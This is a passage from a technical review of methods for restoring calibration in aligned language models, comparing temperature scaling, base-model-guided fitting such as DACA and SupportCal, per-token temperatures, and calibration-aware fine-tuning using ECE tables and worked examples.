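The same temperature worked less evenly for a model from another developer. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, applied it to Llama-2-Chat 70B on the 57 subjects of MMLU. The average ECE across subjects fell from 0.174 to 0.112, but ECE rose in 15 subjects. In jurisprudence, where the chat model had been fairly well calibrated, the high temperature made it underconfident and raised ECE from 0.072 to 0.235.

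A developer can instead fit $T$ to each task by minimising the log loss on labelled answers, but this needs enough labels. A model that is right 70% of the time will get five out of five questions right in 17% of cases. The best $T$ for those five answers is then as close to zero as possible, which makes the model completely certain. With five labelled examples per subject, He and colleagues got an average ECE of 0.150, worse than with the fixed $T$ of 2.5, and ECE rose in 23 subjects. A more flexible correction, which estimates accuracy separately at each level of confidence, raised the average to 0.232.

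### Fitting the temperature to the base model

He and colleagues get more information from five examples by using the base model's predictions. A label gives only the right answer, whereas the base model gives a probability for every option. They choose the $T$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,p_{T}(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr),$$

where $p_T$ is the tuned model's distribution after scaling. This is forward KL, so the method is a small case of distribution matching, with the base model as the target and only one number to train.

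The average ECE over the 57 subjects fell to 0.096, and ECE rose in only eight. Part of the remaining error may be noise, because some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. If 100 answers are spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE of roughly 0.1. Across the seven tasks He and colleagues tested, only their repair improved on the untreated model every time.

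The fitted temperatures differed widely between tasks:

| Task | Fitted $T$ |
|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 1.25 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 1.29 |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 1.33 |
| MMLU | 2.27 |
| LogiQA | 2.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.05 |
| CivilComments (toxic or harmless comments) | 3.62 |

On a question with two options, the lowest of these temperatures lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.91, and the highest lowers it to 0.69. If alignment had sharpened all of the base model's probabilities equally, the fitted temperatures would have been about the same.

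The method requires a well-calibrated base model, and the base model's calibration depends on the prompt. He and colleagues distinguish a model's uncertainty about the answer from its uncertainty about the format. Without solved examples, a base model often gives much of its probability to openings other than an option letter, so its confidence in every letter is too low. Five solved examples show it the format and bring its confidence close to its accuracy. Examples also changed the format of the aligned models' answers but hardly reduced their overconfidence, so better prompting alone did not undo the effect of alignment.

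### Using unlabelled questions

Some developers have the base model but no labelled answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* introduced DACA for this case. It also fits $T$ to the base model's probabilities, but uses only questions on which the base and tuned models choose the same answer. Including questions on which they disagree can make $T$ far too high. If the base model gives A a probability of 0.7 and the tuned model gives B 0.76, every increase in $T$, however large, brings the tuned model closer to the base model. Enough such questions would make the tuned model underconfident on all the others.

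Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, object that leaving out the questions on which a model disagrees with its base discards too much. In their tests, the median model disagreed with its base on 28.9% of questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, and on 46.7% from MathQA, a set of math word problems. ECE fell when they put some of these questions back, was lowest with about 40% to 60% of them included, and rose again with nearly all of them included.

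They also prove a condition for the best temperature $T$ to be finite. It compares two averages of the tuned model's logits for each question, one weighted by the base model's probabilities and one plain. The best $T$ is finite only if, averaged over all the questions, the weighted average is higher than the plain one. For example, suppose the tuned model's logits for four options are 1, 3, 0 and 0, so it chooses the second option, while the base model prefers the first.

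| Base probabilities | Weighted average logit | Difference from plain average | Base model's relative support for the tuned model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 0.80, 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.0625 |

The first disagreement is harmless because the base model gives the tuned model's answer nearly the same probability as its own. The second pushes $T$ towards infinity. SupportCal therefore weights each disagreement using the last column, which is the base probability of the tuned model's answer divided by the highest base probability. It multiplies this ratio by the average support for the same answer from other base models of similar size. Questions on which the tuned and base models agree keep their full weight.

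The next table compares average ECEs for 12 tuned models on MedMCQA and seven on MathQA. SupportCal's results are from the better of its two settings. CAPE, which needs no base model, averages a model's predictions over several orderings of the answer options.

| Repair | MedMCQA | MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.319 | 0.264 |
| CAPE | 0.180 | 0.075 |
| DACA | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| SupportCal | 0.051 | 0.057 |

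SupportCal removed 84% of the calibration error on MedMCQA and 78% on MathQA. The table has no base-model row, so it does not show what share of the lost calibration the method recovered. If the base models had an average ECE of 0.04 on MedMCQA, for instance, the share would be 96%. The tuned models include Gemma 3 and Qwen3, which are much newer than the model Kadavath and colleagues tested, so one temperature per task can still correct most of the overconfidence in newer models.

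CAPE's result on MathQA suggests that part of the overconfidence came from the order of the options. Asking the models to state their confidence gave average ECEs of 0.383 and 0.522, both worse than those of the untreated token probabilities. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, had usually found stated confidence to be better calibrated than confidence estimated from samples.

SupportCal selects the available base models that agree most with the tuned model on the disputed questions, so their support is not independent evidence that the tuned model is right. It still improved on DACA for all 12 models on MedMCQA and, in the better setting, all seven on MathQA. The improvement was smaller on a test of classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral, where SupportCal lowered the average ECE from DACA's 0.166 to 0.151.

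*BaseCal* uses the base model more directly. Luo and colleagues describe two versions, neither of which needs labelled answers. The first takes confidence from the base model, which re-evaluates the tuned model's answers, so both models have to run on every question. The second trains a small component to translate the tuned model's internal states into ones from which confidence can be read.

### A temperature for each token

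Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, let the temperature vary within a response. They add one layer to the finished model. This layer uses the model's internal state at each token to predict a temperature for the next one, without changing the ranking of possible next tokens.

The layer that sets the temperature is trained on general instructions and responses instead of test questions. When the model's top token matches the recorded one, the loss is ordinary log loss. When it doesn't, the loss is lowest when probability is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. If the layer could produce any distribution, giving the two cases equal weight would make the confidence that minimizes the loss almost equal to the top token's accuracy. For a token that is right 70% of the time, a weight of 0.6 on the second case would lower that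 confidence from 0.7 to 0.61. This fits the reported finding that models started to become underconfident at higher weights. But the layer controls only the temperature, so even equal weights do not guarantee calibration.

The table gives ECE with no repair, with one temperature and with a temperature for each token, in that order.

| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.298 / 0.270 / 0.125 | 0.221 / 0.187 / 0.069 | 0.507 / 0.492 / 0.197 |
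| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.228 / 0.175 / 0.092 | 0.150 / 0.065 / 0.061 | 0.484 / 0.443 / 0.192 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.141 / 0.093 / 0.050 | 0.272 / 0.269 / 0.254 | 0.372 / 0.313 / 0.165 |

The single temperature did much less here than in the tests by He and colleagues or Luo and colleagues, probably because of the data used to fit it. Xie and colleagues fitted it to whole responses, in which few of the tokens carry an answer or a fact. A temperature that suits the other tokens can leave the model overconfident about those few. Separate temperatures avoid this compromise, but the result also depends on the loss used to fit them. When ordinary log loss or label smoothing replaced the loss Xie and colleagues used, the same added layer left Llama-2-7B-Chat with an ECE of at least 0.149 on MMLU.

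### Fine-tuning the model again

Unlike scaling, the method that Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) propose in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* changes the model's weights. They think that alignment teaches a model to favour one of two responses too strongly, and that this overconfidence carries over to the options of multiple-choice questions. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is supervised fine-tuning on questions with known answers, using the log loss on the answer letter alone, which penalises confidence in wrong letters.

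A second version, RCFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the question, which is meant to teach it more about the subject. RCFT also penalizes miscalibration. At intervals, it sorts the training questions into bins by confidence, measures accuracy in each bin, and pulls the model's top probability towards that accuracy.

They trained four aligned 7- or 8-billion-parameter models on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. They tested them on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets and on ARC-Challenge, which they did not train on. The table averages the results over the four models. Classwise ECE checks the probability of every option instead of only the chosen one. For example, it checks whether option B is right 20% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 0.2.

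| Repair | ECE, same datasets | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Classwise ECE, same datasets | Accuracy, same datasets | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.093 | 57.8% | 68.1% |
| One temperature | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.039 | 57.8% | 68.1% |
| CFT | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.067 | 60.0% | 72.8% |
| RCFT | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.073 | 77.9% | 72.2% |

CFT had the lowest ECE on average and raised accuracy slightly. But temperature scaling had a lower classwise ECE than CFT for all four models on the familiar datasets. CFT may therefore have corrected the confidence in the chosen answer while leaving the other options' probabilities less well calibrated, which would matter to anyone who uses the whole distribution. On ARC-Challenge, CFT had the lower classwise ECE for three of the four models.

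RCFT's 20-point gain in accuracy is surprisingly large for 3,000 training questions. Little of it came from learning more science in general, since RCFT and CFT did about equally well on ARC-Challenge.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues explain the difference in calibration by distinguishing two regimes. They define a target model as the most accurate one that an architecture can produce with an ECE of zero. A model less accurate than this target is in the calibratable regime, where calibration can improve without reducing accuracy. A more accurate model is in the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error is unavoidable. They place CFT in the first regime and RCFT in the second.

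The second regime follows from the definition, because a more accurate model with an ECE of zero would itself be the target. A developer cannot find the threshold from the definition, and Xiao, Hou and colleagues leave locating it as an open problem. The definition also does not limit what scaling or relabelling can do afterwards. A model that answers four-option questions with 78% accuracy could give every chosen answer a confidence of 0.78 and divide the remaining probability equally among the other three options. Its accuracy would stay the same, and the ECE for its chosen answers would be zero. The regimes may still describe a real difficulty in training one network to be both accurate and calibrated, but RCFT's higher ECE alone does not show that the limit exists.

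The fine-tuning mostly preserved the models' quality as assistants. GPT-4 rated the CFT model's response better than the original model's in 46% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, also change the weights, because they expect a temperature fitted on one dataset to fail on others. Their method, CALM, solves two linked problems, an arrangement called bilevel optimisation:

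1. The inner problem trains the model on known answers with log loss, after giving each token in the vocabulary its own temperature and an added shift.
2. The outer problem adjusts these temperatures and shifts to make the model's predictions on separate questions as spread out as possible. This step needs no labels.

Solving both exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so CALM approximates the solution with ordinary gradients. Jin and colleagues tested it on the same four models that Xiao, Hou and colleagues used and report good calibration, especially on unfamiliar datasets.

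The outer objective spreads out a model's predictions whether or not the model is overconfident. This will at first bring an overconfident model's confidence closer to its accuracy, but the entropy of the predictions doesn't indicate when to stop, so the log loss in the inner problem has to limit the spreading. If a model is already underconfident, as base models were when they reasoned through grade-school math, the outer objective would make it more underconfident.

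### New subjects and free-form answers

In the tests by Xiao, Hou and colleagues, a single temperature removed 54% of the average calibration error on familiar datasets and 35% on ARC-Challenge, while CFT removed 74% and 65%. The reductions varied widely between models. On ARC-Challenge, the temperature lowered ECE from 0.085 to 0.022 for Vicuna-7B but only from 0.133 to 0.116 for OLMo 2 7B. The test by Xie and colleagues was more demanding because they never trained their added layer on multiple-choice or trivia questions. The layer improved on the untreated model's calibration in all nine comparisons, though very little for Qwen on TriviaQA.

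In that study, Xie and colleagues tested free-form answers on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, but they used the average probability of an answer's tokens as its confidence. They did not measure semantic confidence, which depends on how often sampled answers agree. A token temperature can change semantic confidence in unexpected ways. Suppose a model gives the right answer in a single wording with probability 0.7 and a wrong answer in three wordings with probability 0.1 each. Applying a temperature of 2.5 to these four strings lowers the right answer's total probability to 0.42 and raises the wrong answer's to 0.58. The wrong answer is now the most common meaning, even though the right answer is still the most likely string. Scaling each token separately would give somewhat different numbers but can cause the same problem.

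To avoid this, a developer could sample at temperature 1, group the answers by meaning and rescale each group's share of the answers. This would change the reported confidence but not the text. Jin and colleagues group samples this way when they test CALM on open-ended questions, though they don't rescale the shares. Their test therefore addresses semantic calibration more directly than the token-level results do.

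### What a low ECE can hide

A repair can lower ECE while leaving confidence almost useless for deciding which answers to trust. Suppose a model states confidences between 0.9 and 0.99 but is right only 52% of the time, and the fitted temperature is 48. Dividing the log odds of each stated confidence by 48 turns 0.9 into 0.511 and 0.99 into 0.524. The rescaled confidences can have a very low ECE. But in selective prediction, where a model answers only when its confidence is above a chosen threshold, a threshold of 0.8 would accept every answer before the repair and none after it.

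On this scale, the order of the answers by confidence does not change, so an adjusted threshold would select the same answers as before. The repaired confidences will not separate right answers from wrong ones if the original confidences did not. With more than two options, however, a temperature can change the order. Suppose the model gives two options 0.52 and 0.48 on one question, and four options 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 on another. It is slightly more confident on the second question, but at $T = 2$ its confidence becomes 0.51 on the first and 0.39 on the second.

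Proper scores, such as the Brier score, reveal some of these problems. For Llama-2-13B-Chat on TriviaQA, Xie and colleagues' separate temperatures gave a slightly lower ECE than a single temperature (0.061 versus 0.065) but a worse Brier score (0.200 versus 0.185), which was no better than without any repair. On TruthfulQA, the repair removed most of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model's calibration error, but the model's Brier score was still 0.264, worse than the 0.218 it would have received if every answer had been given a confidence of 0.322, the model's accuracy.

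When Xiao, Hou and colleagues trained a model on their calibration penalty alone, it guessed at random among the four options, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

### What repair costs

Temperature scaling is by far the cheapest repair. Once someone has fitted $T$, using it costs one division for each logit. The other methods need more:

| Repair | Needed to fit it | Extra cost in use |
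|---|---|---|
| Temperature from labels | Labelled answers for each task | Almost none |
| Temperature from the base model | The base model and a few examples for each task | Almost none |
| SupportCal | Unlabelled questions for each task and several base models | Almost none |
| Temperature for each token | General instruction data and training for one added layer | One more layer |
| CFT | 3,000 labelled questions and two 40-gigabyte GPUs in the main experiment | None |

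CALM also adds nothing that a second model has to compute in use, but its linked problems make fine-tuning more expensive than CFT's.

Changing the original objective takes more compute and may require access to earlier versions of the model. Developers often do not release the pretrained or SFT version, so CFT starts from the finished model. Damani and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 20,000 questions to train their model to state its confidence accurately. Spectrum Tuning kept its models close to base-level calibration but did not produce normal chat assistants. Label smoothing is an exception because it adds almost no compute to supervised fine-tuning, but a developer has to choose it before training.

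Applying a temperature only to the model's reported confidence leaves its answers unchanged, while retraining can change them. Raising the sampling temperature would also change the answers, but it would make unlikely and nonsensical words more common.

An experiment by He and colleagues suggests a simpler change to the objective, which is to train only the format of answers. They trained Llama-1 7B on simple multiple-choice questions in which it had to find the option containing a given word. Training only the format kept the model's MMLU calibration close to that of the base model given solved examples, while training the choice of answer made it overconfident on MMLU. DPO on the choice had the worst effect. DPO on the format alone compared pairs of responses with the same letter, preferring "(A)" to "It's (A)", and still raised accuracy on the simple questions from 70.3% to 95.8%. He and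 colleagues call this a proof of concept because nobody yet knows how to separate the format from the choice of answer in open-ended responses.
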